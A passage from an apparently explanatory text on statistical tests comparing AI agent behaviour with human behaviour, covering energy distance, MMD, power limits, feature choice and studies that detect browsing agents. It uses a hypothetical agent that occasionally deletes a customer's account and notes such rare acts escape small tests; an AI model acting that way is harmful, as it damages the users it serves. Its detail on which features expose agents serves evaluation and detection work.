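The energy distance is therefore one choice among many, and Sejdinovic and colleagues tested some alternatives. The most common in machine learning is the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance along a bell curve. The analyst must set the curve's width, often to the median distance between observations. With that width, the Gaussian kernel detected differences in means about as well as the energy distance did. It was much better at detecting differences in variance, although its advantage shrank as the number of features grew.

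Another option is to raise each distance to a power q between 0 and 2 before averaging. The ordinary energy distance uses q = 1. Smaller powers give more weight to fine detail. With q = 1/3, the test almost always detected rapid ripples in a bell curve that both the ordinary energy distance and the Gaussian kernel often missed. Larger powers worked better when the means differed in one feature and the other features were noise. The analyst has to choose the kernel or the power, like the features, before seeing the data.

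### Units and scaling

When the test uses one feature, changing its unit from seconds to milliseconds multiplies D² by 1,000 in every relabelling, so the p-value stays the same. With several features, the choice of units can change the result. Suppose two sessions differ by 0.2 seconds in average pause and by 30 seconds in total duration. If both features are in seconds, the distance between the sessions is 30.0007, and the pauses contribute almost nothing. If the pauses are in milliseconds instead, the distance is 202.2, and the durations contribute very little. An agent with human-like durations but unusual pauses might therefore pass the test when pauses are in seconds and fail it when they are in milliseconds.

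The usual remedy is to standardise the features by dividing each by its standard deviation. This removes the arbitrary effect of units, but it assumes that one standard deviation of pause length matters as much as one standard deviation of duration. Because every feature then has the same weight, a test with five measures of timing and one of mouse movement would mostly measure timing. An analyst who cares more about one aspect of behaviour could justify other weights.

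Stone mentions a stronger version called whitening, which also removes the correlations between features. Whitening gives more weight to combinations of features that hardly vary. This helps if people almost never depart from a pattern and the agent does, but it can also magnify measurement noise.

The standard deviations should come from the pooled sample of people and agent runs, or from separate data. Standardising each sample by its own standard deviation would make an agent with half the human spread look as variable as people. The analyst could also use the human sample's standard deviations alone, but would have to recalculate them after every shuffle. Otherwise, the scaling would depend on the actual labels and the permutation test would no longer be exact.

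### Software and comparisons with other tests

Calculating the energy distance requires the distance between every pair of observations. For 80 sessions that is 3,160 distances, but for 16,000 observations it is 128 million. Shuffling changes only the labels, so PTED and Chaibub Neto's algorithm both calculate the distances once and reuse them, which doesn't affect the p-value. On a graphics processor, PTED took about 8 milliseconds to compare samples of 2,048 small images.

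For very large samples, PTED offers an approximation that selects some observations as landmarks and calculates only the distances from these to all the observations. The number of distances then grows in proportion to the sample size instead of its square. The program shuffles labels among the landmarks and, separately, among the other observations. The test therefore remains exact but loses some power. In one experiment, Stone used 512 landmarks out of 8,192 observations and made the test nearly ten times faster with almost no loss of power.

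Stone also compared PTED with five other methods on artificial data and images. The first was the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, applied to each observation's position along the direction in which the data vary most. The second was an MMD with a Gaussian kernel. The third, PQMass, divides the space into cells and compares the number of observations in each. The last two, FID and FLD, are scores for comparing generated images with real ones, and they do not produce p-values.

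On single normally distributed features, with 100 observations per sample, PTED was somewhat more sensitive than Kolmogorov-Smirnov to changes in the mean and the standard deviation, and the MMD performed almost identically to PTED. Larger contrasts appeared in other experiments:

| Difference between the samples | Methods that missed it |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to images of handwritten digits | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, PQMass |
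| Too few images of the digit zero | FID, FLD |
| Images that blend two digits | FLD |
| A model that nearly copied its training data | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, MMD, FID |
| A model that blurred two crescent shapes together | PTED, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, MMD, FID |
| One extreme value in an otherwise matching sample | All |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test fails on noisy images because noise spread over all 784 pixels barely changes an image's projection onto any one direction. Stone concludes that a method tends either to be about as sensitive as other methods or to miss a difference altogether, so detecting many kinds of difference is more valuable than a small gain in power.

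PTED detected the copying because Stone ran it as a two-tailed test, which also rejects when D² is unusually small. The model placed a narrow bell curve on each of its 256 training points, so its output resembled those points more closely than a fresh sample would. An agent that replayed recorded human sessions would also produce an unusually small D² when compared with those sessions. The MMD could have detected the copying too, but analysts rarely run it as a two-tailed test.

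PTED failed to reject a visibly wrong model in the blurred-crescents test, a result Stone leaves out when summarising PTED as the only method with competitive sensitivity on every test. None of the experiments used behavioural data. They give good reason to prefer the energy distance or an MMD to a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a single projection, but little reason to prefer the energy distance to an MMD.

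No method detected the single extreme value, however far away Stone placed it. An exact test must allow for the chance that both distributions contain a rare extreme group and only one sample happened to include a member of it. The test can detect several extreme values. If six of the firm's 40 agent runs were about equally far from everything else and no human session was, only 2.6% of relabellings would put all six in the same group, and the test would reject. But a single disastrous run, such as the agent deleting a customer's account, would not change the result, even if it mattered more to the firm than the other 39.

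## Which differences the tests can find, and with how much data

A permutation test limits false positives at any sample size, but its power depends on how the agent differs from people and on the number of sessions. When the observations are independent, an analyst can use theory to predict which differences a test is likely to find.

### Consistency

Both tests are consistent, meaning their power against any fixed difference in the tested features approaches 100% as the samples grow. In the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the two empirical distribution functions approach the true distribution functions, so D approaches the gap between the true ones. The threshold shrinks towards zero, so D eventually exceeds it if there is any gap. The same reasoning applies to the energy distance, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Decreasing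 Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that consistency also holds when the threshold comes from shuffled labels.

Consistency means that some sample size is large enough to detect any given difference, but no single sample size is large enough for every difference. However many sessions the firm records, an agent could behave so much like people that the test would reject barely more than 5% of the time. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) points out that, for this reason, no general formula can give the power of these tests.

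Each test is also much better at finding some kinds of difference than others. *New Tests of Uniformity on the Compact Classical Groups* (2016) cites Janssen's result that any test comparing one sample with a known distribution has poor power against small differences, except for a limited number of kinds. A two-sample test can hardly do better, since it must estimate both distributions from data.

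The energy distance is most sensitive to differences in means. Langmore (2025), in *Moment Expansions of the Energy Distance*, shows that when two distributions are close, a difference in means contributes more than a difference in variances. For a single normally distributed feature, the approximation is

$$D^2 \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left(\delta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2\right)$$

where δ is the difference in means and e the difference in standard deviations, both in units of the human standard deviation. A shift of 0.2 gives a D² of about 0.023, while a spread that is 20% too small gives only about 0.012. This fits the simulations by Guchenko, whose combined test beat the energy distance in every case except a difference in means. One of those cases was a distribution with very heavy tails.

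### Rare behaviour

For rare behaviour there is a limit on power that applies to every possible test. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event:

$$TV(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The event A can be anything that might happen in a session, such as two long pauses followed by an account deletion. The true Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is the same maximum taken only over events of the form "the feature is at most x", so it cannot exceed the total variation distance.

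Suppose that an agent behaves exactly like people except in a share ε of its runs, when it does something people never do. The total variation distance is then ε. If the firm records m runs, the probability that none of them contains the unusual act is (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that case the data look just as they would under the null hypothesis, and the test rejects with probability α, its false-positive rate. In all other cases, the test can at best always reject. Therefore

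$$\text{power} \le \alpha + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The bound holds for any two distributions at total variation distance ε. Each agent run can be paired with a hypothetical human run so that the two are identical with probability 1 − ε, while each follows its own distribution. All m pairs match with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, and when they do, the test gives the same result on the agent runs as on the human runs. The power can therefore exceed the false-positive rate by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, the probability that at least one pair does not match.

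For an act that occurs in one agent run in 1,000, and a test at the 5% level, the limits are:

| Agent runs | Chance that the act appears at all | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| 1,386 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | 100% |

The number of people limits power in the same way. If the firm compares 10,000 agent runs with 40 people, the act will appear in about ten of the runs, but 40 people are too few to show that people do it less than once in 1,000 sessions. The highest possible power is still 8.9%.

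Actual tests need far more data than these limits suggest. With equal samples, a permutation test that counts the act can reject only if the act occurs at least six times in the agent runs and never among people. For an 80% chance of this, the firm would need about 7,900 sessions on each side. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would need many more. If the act changes the tested feature only at the extreme end of its range, the true gap is 0.001, and the test's threshold falls to that value at about 3.7 million sessions on each side.

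An agent that deletes a customer's account once in 1,000 runs will usually pass a comparison based on 100 runs. No better statistic can prevent this, because about nine in ten such studies contain no deletion. Even with no deletions in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level.

More runs would help, and so would different tasks, because ε depends on the tasks. If the firm finds situations in which the agent deletes the account in 5% of runs, 100 runs in those situations have a 99.4% chance of including at least one deletion. The firm also doesn't need a significant test result to respond to a deletion it has seen.

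### Many features and "fair" alternatives

An analyst who doesn't know where an agent might differ from people may want to include as many features as possible, and the energy distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) accept any number. With a sample of size n, the error in estimating the MMD shrinks as 1/√n regardless of the number of features. Reddi and colleagues show that this does not imply good power, because the true MMD can also become very small as features are added. The error rate was one reason many researchers believed that both measures worked well with hundreds of features.

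Earlier simulations disagreed about how power changes as features are added because they made different assumptions about the new features. Suppose that each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and that the agent's mean is 1 higher than the human mean in the first feature. As the number of features d grows, the added features could have no difference in means, which makes the full difference (1, 0, 0, …, 0), or the same difference as the first, which makes it (1, 1, 1, …, 1). Power fell quickly in one set of experiments that made the first assumption and hardly changed in another that made the second.

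Reddi and colleagues propose comparing tests on "fair alternatives", for which the Kullback-Leibler divergence stays constant as the number of features, d, grows. This divergence is the average log ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give to an observation, and it measures how much evidence each observation provides. For independent normal features with standard deviation 1, it is half the squared length of the difference in means. A difference of (1, 0, …, 0) therefore gives 1/2 for any d, while (1, 1, …, 1) gives d/2, so the second problem gets easier as features are added.

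Against fair alternatives, statistical power fell polynomially as the dimension d grew. For a shift between normal distributions, the squared MMD shrank as 1/d even with the best kernel width. The random variation in its estimate shrinks only as 1/√d, so the difference becomes harder to distinguish from chance as d grows.

Ramdas and colleagues give a formula for the power against a difference in means. For n observations per sample and independent features with standard deviation 1, a test at the 5% level has power

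$$\Phi\left(\frac{n|\delta|^2/\sqrt{8} - 1.645\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{d + n|\delta|^2}}\right)$$

where |δ| is the length of the difference in means. The formula is an approximation for large d. Take an agent whose mean is 0.8 standard deviations too high in one feature. With 40 sessions a side, a t-test on that feature alone would detect the difference about 94% of the time. If the analyst adds 99 features that do not differ, the formula gives a power of 25%. With 1,000 features in total it gives 9%. When the shift is small, the number of sessions must grow in proportion to √d to keep the power constant, so 100 times as many features require ten times as many sessions.

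Ramdas and colleagues prove this for the MMD with a wide Gaussian kernel and for a modified energy distance. For the ordinary energy distance they have only simulations, which give the same result. They also prove that, for independent normal features with equal variances, no test can guarantee higher power without knowing which features differ. The loss of power therefore comes from searching many features at once, and another general-purpose test could not avoid it.

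Whether a fair alternative is realistic depends on the features. *A two-sample test based on averaged Wilcoxon rank sums over interpoint distances* (2024) reports simulations with 25 to 100 observations per sample. The energy-distance test of Baringhaus and Franz, called Cramér's test in the paper, lost power rapidly as features were added. The paper's own test, which uses the ranks of the distances between observations, was less powerful with few features but kept its power better with many. When every feature differed slightly, the rank test's power rose towards 100% as features were added. Extra features can help if the analyst has reason to expect a difference in most of them.

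### Differences that disappear in long vectors

A large number of features also changes which differences the energy distance can detect. The squared Euclidean distance between two sessions is a sum of d terms, one for each feature. If the features depend only weakly on each other, their random variations mostly cancel out, and the sum stays close to its average. This average depends on the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the features. Writing V_H for the total variance of the human sessions and V_A for that of the agent's, Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, obtain

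$$D^2 \approx 2\sqrt{V_H + V_A + |\delta|^2} - \sqrt{2V_H} - \sqrt{2V_A}$$

In simulations with normal data, where one distribution had twice the variance of the other, the simulated value was within 2% of the approximation for 20 to 100 features.

The right-hand side is zero whenever the means and the total variances are equal. An agent that varies too much in half its features and too little in the other half could therefore have a D² close to zero, even though every feature has the wrong distribution.

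Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, reach a similar result for permutation tests, including those that use the MMD with a Gaussian kernel. They also examine the L¹ distance, which adds up the absolute differences in each feature. The energy distance based on L¹ is the sum of each feature's energy distance, so it can detect any difference in the distribution of a single feature but ignores how features combine.

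In one simulation, Zhu and Shao compared samples of 70 and 30 observations with 500 features each. All the features in one sample were normally distributed, while some in the other took only the values −1 and 1, with the same mean and variance. Only the L¹ test gained power as the share of two-valued features grew.

This matters for an analyst who flattens each trajectory into one long vector, such as by treating its 200 pauses as 200 features. Two of Zhu and Shao's examples correspond to comparing people who choose between two buttons at random at every step with agents whose choices depend on earlier ones. One agent chooses at random on odd-numbered steps and repeats that choice on the next step. Another makes two random choices, and its third depends on whether the first two matched. Both agents press each button with probability one half at every step, as people do. All the distance-based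 tests lost substantial power against the first agent. Against the second, they should in theory reject no more often than under the null hypothesis, and the simulations agreed.

Langmore shows that, for a vector of d steps in which only nearby steps are related, a difference in the covariance between steps contributes about 1/d as much to D² as a difference in the variance of each step. Suppose the agent and people differ only in the correlation between neighbouring pauses, by 0.3. In a vector of 200 pauses, this contributes as much to D² as shifting every pause by 0.015 standard deviations. By the formula of Ramdas and colleagues, a test with 40 sessions a side has less than 6% power to detect a shift of that size.

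The same difference is easy to find with a feature that measures it directly, such as the correlation between neighbouring pauses within each session. Chance alone makes this correlation vary by about 0.07 from session to session. A difference of 0.3 is more than four times as large, so five sessions on each side would usually be enough if people differ little from one another in this respect. Tests built for sequences use the same idea more generally.

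### How many sessions for how many features

These results do not contradict consistency, which applies when the number of features stays fixed while the samples grow. Chakraborty and Zhang instead fix the number of sessions and let the number of features grow. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) analyses the case where both grow, for the energy distance and several versions of the MMD. N is the total number of human and agent sessions.

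| Growth of N and d | What the test mainly detects |
|---|---|
| N stays fixed while d grows, or N grows more slowly than √d | Means and total variance |
| N grows more slowly than d^1.5 | Means, variances and covariances |
| N grows more slowly than d^3.5 | The first four moments, which include skewness and heaviness of tails |
| d stays fixed while N grows | Any difference |

For 200 features, √d is 14, d^1.5 is about 2,800 and d^3.5 is about 113 million. The firm's 80 sessions fall between the first two values, where Yan and Zhang find that whether the test detects a difference in covariances depends on the size of the difference. With five features the values are about 2, 11 and 280, so the test could detect much more with the same 80 sessions. The theorems concern rates of growth, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

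Zhu and Shao consider the case where the number of sessions grows, but the product of the two sample sizes grows more slowly than the vector length d. They prove that the Euclidean test then has no power beyond its false-positive rate if the differences in means and total variance are small enough. With 40 sessions a side, the product is 1,600, so the theorem would apply only to vectors with far more than 1,600 features. Their simulations showed the same pattern outside this range, with 500 features and samples of 70 and 30.

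All of these results require features that depend only weakly on each other, and Yan and Zhang exclude the case in which all pairs of features are equally correlated. Human pauses may well come close to that case, because a slow typist makes long pauses throughout a session. The distances between sessions then depend heavily on typing speed, and the energy distance can detect differences in how speed varies from person to person. It may still miss subtler differences between steps.

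### Proposed repairs

Zhu and Shao recommend the L¹ distance as a first test when there are many features. On recordings of kitchen appliances' electricity use and of earthquakes, it had more power than the Euclidean distance and the other methods they tried. It would detect an agent whose individual pauses have the wrong distribution, but would miss both of the button-pressing agents.

Chakraborty and Zhang divide the features into small groups, calculate a distance within each group, and take the square root of the sum of these distances. The resulting test can detect any difference in the joint distribution within a group. For a trajectory, the natural groups are runs of consecutive steps. Pairs would be enough to detect the agent that repeats its previous choice, but the agent with the three-step rule would require groups of three. Chakraborty and Zhang do not say how best to choose the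 groups, but suggest that it may require knowledge of the subject.

A third proposal is to get more information from the kernel. *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon* (2025) argues that current kernel tests compare only averages of the transformed data, and so miss some of the separation a kernel can create between two distributions. The underlying difficulty, according to the paper, is that distributions with many features can differ in too many ways for one general test to cover. Someone who knows in advance which differences matter is usually better off testing a few features that measure them.

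### Trivial differences in large samples

Large samples create the opposite problem. For two samples of size n, the large-sample formula for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold reduces to about 1.92/√n.

| Sessions on each side | Threshold for D |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.304 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 |

When the number of features is fixed, the threshold for the energy distance D² shrinks as 1/n, so the threshold for D shrinks as 1/√n. For either test, quadrupling the data roughly halves the smallest shift in the mean that the test can reliably detect.

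Suppose people's average pause per session is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, and the agent's has the same distribution shifted up by 20 milliseconds. A typical screen takes about that long to redraw, so the shift could come from the equipment rather than the agent. The shift is 0.05 standard deviations, and the true maximum gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.020. A study with 40 sessions a side would almost never detect the difference. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's significance threshold falls to 0.020 at about 9,300 sessions a side, and with 100,000 a side, an observed gap of 0.020 would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷.

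Such a p-value is strong evidence that the distributions are not identical, but the difference is still only 20 milliseconds. Hardly any agent will match people exactly, and two groups of people recruited through different websites would probably not match each other exactly either. With enough sessions, the test would reject in both cases. To decide whether a difference matters, the analyst has to compare its size with an equivalence margin, the largest difference they decided in advance to treat as unimportant.

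The differences a test detects most easily are not necessarily the most important. With 10,000 sessions a side, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would probably reject an agent whose pauses are 20 milliseconds longer than a human's. An agent that deletes an account in one session in 1,000 would do so about ten times in the same study, but this would change D by only about 0.001, a nineteenth of the threshold for rejection.

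## Turning behaviour into numbers

The two results above depend on using pause length as the feature. Comparing the number of account deletions in the same sessions would probably have reversed both results. The analyst has to decide how to turn trajectories into numbers before running either test.

### What a feature leaves out

If the distribution of a feature differs between people and the agent, the distribution of their full trajectories must differ too, because any event defined by the feature is also an event in the full trajectories. The total variation distance between the two feature distributions therefore cannot exceed the distance between the two trajectory distributions. It can be smaller, so a feature may miss a difference in behaviour.

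In the study of browsing agents by Wang and colleagues, similar rates of delete-key use hid different behaviour. Delete keys made up 7% of keystrokes for an agent called Manus and 2% for one called Skyvern, and people's rates were similar. But Manus pressed delete to clear a field before filling it in, Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted all of it and typed an equivalent one, and people were probably correcting mistakes. People also often press the next key before releasing the last one. None of the study's 50 behavioural features measures this overlap, so an agent could match people on all 50 without ever doing it.

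A test can reject because of an irrelevant difference. Browser Use, an open-source agent, is coded to wait 18 milliseconds between keys and hold each key down for 1 millisecond. The test website recorded averages of 5.31 and 10.19 milliseconds respectively, probably because the browser delayed the events and then processed them in bursts. These timings therefore partly measure the browser, and the students in the study used their own computers. The students typed so much more slowly than the agent that the browser's effect hardly matters here, but it could explain a difference of a few milliseconds.

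### Unequal lengths and unordered actions

In the web-form example, every session has 200 pauses, but real sessions vary in length. Cutting them all to the length of the shortest discards the later pauses in longer sessions, and padding the shorter ones with zeros adds pauses that never happened.

Most analysts compute a summary for each session, such as the mean pause, but the mean of a long session varies less than the mean of a short one. Suppose that human and agent pauses are all independent draws from one distribution with a standard deviation of 1 second, but people pause 25 times per session and the agent 100 times. The session means then have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds for people and 0.1 for the agent. If they are roughly normal, the true Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap is 0.16, and the test's threshold falls to that value at about 140 sessions per group. This gap comes from the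 difference in the number of steps, not from any difference in the pauses. Comparing the first 25 pauses of every session, with the number of steps as a separate feature, would distinguish the two kinds of difference.

Clicks on a menu or a banner have no numerical value. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which creates one feature per possible action and sets it to 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others. Any two different actions are then √2 apart, and the energy distance becomes

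$$D^2 = \sqrt{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

where p_a and q_a are the shares of people and agent runs that choose action a. For the earlier example, in which 40%, 20% and 40% of people first clicked on a menu, a banner and a search box, against 20%, 60% and 20% of agent runs, D² is 0.34 in whatever order the elements appear. The equal spacing is still an assumption, since it places "delete account" as far from "save" as "cancel" is. For a whole session, the analyst can use the share of each action, which loses the order unless other features record it.

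### Features that only one side has

Typing rhythm looks like an obvious feature for comparing browsing agents with people. Wang and colleagues found that several agents hardly type at all.

| Agent | How it fills in a text field | Mean time between keys | Mean time a key is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Agent | Triggers a paste event by program | None | None |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | None for text | 66.58 ms |
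| Comet | Triggers a paste event, on Windows after pressing Ctrl+A | None for text | 2.97 ms (Windows) |
| Claude for Chrome | Changes the field's value by program | None | None |
| Skyvern | By program, except for the last 20 characters | 9.52 ms | 11.33 ms |
| Browser Use | Key by key | 5.31 ms | 10.19 ms |
| Manus | Key by key | 1.39 ms | 52.92 ms |

The time between keys is undefined for an agent that fills a field by program. ChatGPT Agent does have a hold time, but it comes from the paste shortcut, in which Ctrl stays down while V is pressed and released. A test on hold times would treat this as typing. Instructions can also change how an agent enters text. When the researchers told all the agents to type rather than paste on the forum task, only Claude switched from filling fields by program to typing, with less than a millisecond between keys.

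Wang and colleagues coded missing values as −1 and added features for whether each kind of interaction occurred. This suits their classifier, which splits the data at thresholds, so −1 is just a value below all the others. It suits the energy distance less well, because that depends on how far apart the values are, which changes with the unit. In milliseconds, −1 is only 2.39 from Manus's average of 1.39, so pasting looks like very fast typing. In seconds, −1 is more than a second from every real keystroke. The unit doesn't affect the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but that test also treats pasting as the fastest typing.

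It is clearer to compare first how often people and the agent type at all, and then their rhythm in the sessions that contain typing. The rhythm comparison covers only part of the behaviour. For Skyvern it covers the last 20 characters of a long text, and it is impossible for an agent that never types.

With all 50 behavioural features, the classifier told the seven agents and the people apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.9994. F1 combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of features needed to detect an agent. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser through Playwright, a widely used automation tool, and added human sessions and synthetic bots. They then trained a classifier on each of the 9,401 combinations of up to five of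 their 17 features, and removed features one at a time from the full set.

The rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in click duration were enough to find every agent session without a false alarm. The researchers could drop four other features, meant to capture a rhythm of waiting for the language model and then acting in bursts, without missing an agent. The two features worked because the agents used Playwright, which does not produce the stream of small pointer movements that a physical mouse does and makes clicks that all last about equally long. A two-sample test on these two features would reject the null hypothesis after a few sessions because of the tool that moves the mouse, so the result would provide little evidence about how the agent decides where to click.

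Another problem with the comparison is that the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agent filled in forms, scrolled and read pages. Choudhary and colleagues removed the features tied most directly to typing and scrolling, and detection stayed perfect. But solving a CAPTCHA requires almost constant mouse movement, unlike reading, so the rate of mouse events may also depend on the task. Recording people doing the agent's tasks would settle this, but the researchers leave that to future work.

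### Simulated users: words or behaviour

The choice of feature can make the same agents look close to people or far from them. Mehri and colleagues sampled 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between users and chatbots. They used a language model to extract the user's goal from each conversation. Each of the 24 simulators received the same goals and pursued them in conversation with a fixed assistant.

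The researchers then turned the conversations into numbers in four steps:

1. A language model described the user's behaviour in six respects: requests, reactions to answers, background information, style, and two standard schemes for labelling what each message does.
2. An embedding model converted each description into a vector of 1,024 numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together.
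3. A clustering algorithm divided the real and simulated vectors into 500 groups.
4. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compared the share of real conversations in each group with the share of simulated ones.

The human-human baseline matched each real conversation with one by a different user who had a similar goal. A repeat of the analysis used embeddings of the raw conversations instead of the descriptions. The table shows the divergence from real users for five of the simulators.

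| | Coding, descriptions | Coding, raw text | Writing, descriptions | Writing, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | – | 0.020 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.059 | 0.466 | 0.319 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.054 | 0.479 | 0.282 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.170 | 0.411 | 0.361 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.387 | 0.039 | 0.579 | 0.343 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.149 | 0.660 | 0.414 |

On coding, raw text made every simulator look fairly close to people, with divergences between 0.039 and 0.170. Raw text largely reflects a conversation's subject, and the simulators had been given the real users' subjects. On writing, raw text showed a sizeable gap, but the descriptions showed a larger one for every simulator. The two methods also ranked the simulators differently. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro was closest to people by the descriptions but sixteenth by raw text. UserLM-8b, a model trained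 to play the user, was seventh by the descriptions and last by raw text.

A test with fifteen annotators gives good evidence that the descriptions capture something people recognise. The annotators saw three descriptions at a time, two of them from the same cluster, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The ranking of simulators also changed little with other embedding models, clustering methods and numbers of clusters. For coding, the clusters showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely produced the terse, commanding messages of real users, and that it greeted and thanked the assistant too much.

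The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The real users had talked to earlier assistants than the one that answered the simulators, so some of the difference may come from the assistants. Divergences also aren't comparable across features. When the researchers used only one of the two labelling schemes, two sets of real users differed by 0.321 on coding. Without the same comparison between real users for raw text, we can't tell whether a simulator with a divergence of 0.039 is as close to real users as they are to each other.

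### Distances between whole trajectories

The energy distance requires only a distance between observations, so an analyst can try to define one directly on trajectories without extracting features first. For sequences of actions, a common choice is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. For movement, dynamic time warping and the Hausdorff distance are popular choices.

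Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares sequences that run at different speeds. Suppose a script notes every second which part of a page is on the screen: 0 for the top, 1 for the middle and 2 for the bottom. A visitor with the record 012 scrolls steadily, while one with 01222 stays at the bottom for three seconds. DTW matches each entry with one or more consecutive entries of the other sequence, always in order, and adds up the differences. The distance is the smallest total that any such matching can achieve. For sequences x and y, a program finds it step by step:

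$$C(i,j) = |x_i - y_j| + \min\{C(i-1,j),\; C(i,j-1),\; C(i-1,j-1)\}$$

C(0,0) is 0, all other values with a zero index are infinite, and the value for the last entries of both sequences is the DTW distance. The distance between 01 and 012 is 1, because the final 2 has to match a 1. Between 01 and 01222 it is 3. Between 012 and 01222 it is 0, because a single 2 can match all three. DTW therefore ignores how long a visitor stays in each place, so it is a poor choice if timing distinguishes the agent from humans.

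The Hausdorff distance between two paths is the largest gap from a point on either path to the nearest point on the other, so one large detour determines the result. It ignores the order in which points are visited, so two people who walk the same street in opposite directions have a distance of zero.

Either distance can mislead if the analyst averages it only between people and the agent. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, trained simulated robot hands to open doors, hammer nails and handle objects. One of their measures was the average DTW distance between agent and human trajectories, rescaled so that a random agent scores 0 and human trajectories compared with each other score 1. This average corresponds to the first term of the energy distance and omits the terms for variation within each group.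 An agent that always repeated the most typical human trajectory could therefore score above 1. For example, if a single feature is normally distributed, its mean is on average 0.80 standard deviations from a random person's value, while two random people's values are on average 1.13 standard deviations apart.

### When the energy distance loses its guarantee

With ordinary Euclidean distance, the energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are equal. *Distance covariance in metric spaces* (Lyons, 2011) explains which other distances keep this property. A distance has negative type if, for any two distributions, twice the mean distance between them is at least the sum of the mean distances within them, so D² cannot be negative. It has strong negative type if, in addition, D² is zero only when the distributions are equal, which is the property needed here.

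Euclidean distance has strong negative type with any number of features. The L¹ distance, which adds up absolute differences, has negative type but not strong negative type. This fits the earlier finding that it ignores how features combine. Lyons's fix for such cases is to raise every distance to a power between 0 and 1, for example by taking its square root.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) does not have negative type, so the squared energy distance D² can be negative. Suppose that every person produces the record 012, while half of the agent's runs produce 01 and half produce 01222. The DTW distance from 012 is 1 to 01 and 0 to 01222, so the mean distance between people and the agent is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The distance between any two people is 0, and two random agent runs are 1.5 apart on average. This gives D² = 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which makes the agent appear closer to people than people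 are to themselves. If the agent always produced 01222, D² would be exactly 0 even though its behaviour differs from people's.

The distances in this example come from *On Recursive Edit Distance Kernels with Application to Time Series Classification* (2010), which also shows that the edit distance lacks negative type. The problem is common in real data. In all 20 of the paper's time-series datasets, the matrix of DTW distances had more than the one positive eigenvalue that negative type allows. The extra eigenvalues made up between 0.24% and 36.7% of the sum of the positive eigenvalues.

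The Hausdorff distance also lacks negative type. If two paths pass the same three widely separated places and differ only in how far they swerve at each one, the Hausdorff distance between them is the largest of the three differences. Lyons lists this largest-difference distance among those without negative type for three or more coordinates.

None of this affects the false-positive rate, because a permutation test is exact for any statistic, but the test may miss some real differences. *Same But Different* (2019) notes that distance correlation, a related measure, remains informative without strong negative type, but that nobody has characterised which relationships it then misses.

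Mizuno, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Editable Map-Conditioned Trajectory Generation for Human Mobility Simulation*, acknowledge the problem and try to work around it. Their model uses a road map to generate the movements of people in a square kilometre of Japan. For each of 110 test areas, they generated 100 trajectories with the correct map and 100 with the map of another area, and calculated the energy distance of each set from 100 real trajectories. They rely only on the difference between the two values, and count the areas in which the correct map gave the smaller distance. For the better of two versions of the model, it did so in 60% of areas with the Hausdorff distance (p = 0.021) and in 57% with DTW (p = 0.074).

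If the map made no difference to the model, neither set would have an advantage, so the count is reasonable evidence that the map matters. But taking differences does not restore the guarantee. In the screen example, a perfect simulator would produce only 012 and have a D² of 0, while a wrong one that mixed 01 and 01222 would have a D² of −0.5 and be ranked closer. "Closer to real people" therefore means only closer by this measure. A safer method is to build a positive definite kernel from the trajectory distance, as the 2010 paper does for classification, and use it in the maximum mean discrepancy, which then cannot be negative.

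### Letting a classifier find the difference

Another way to avoid choosing features by hand is to train a classifier to distinguish agent sessions from human ones and use its score as the feature. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) examines this approach, which trains the classifier on one part of the data and measures its accuracy on the other. If agent and human sessions have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance on new sessions.

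Accuracy also has a direct interpretation. With equal numbers of human and agent sessions, the best possible classifier has accuracy

$$\frac{1 + TV}{2}$$

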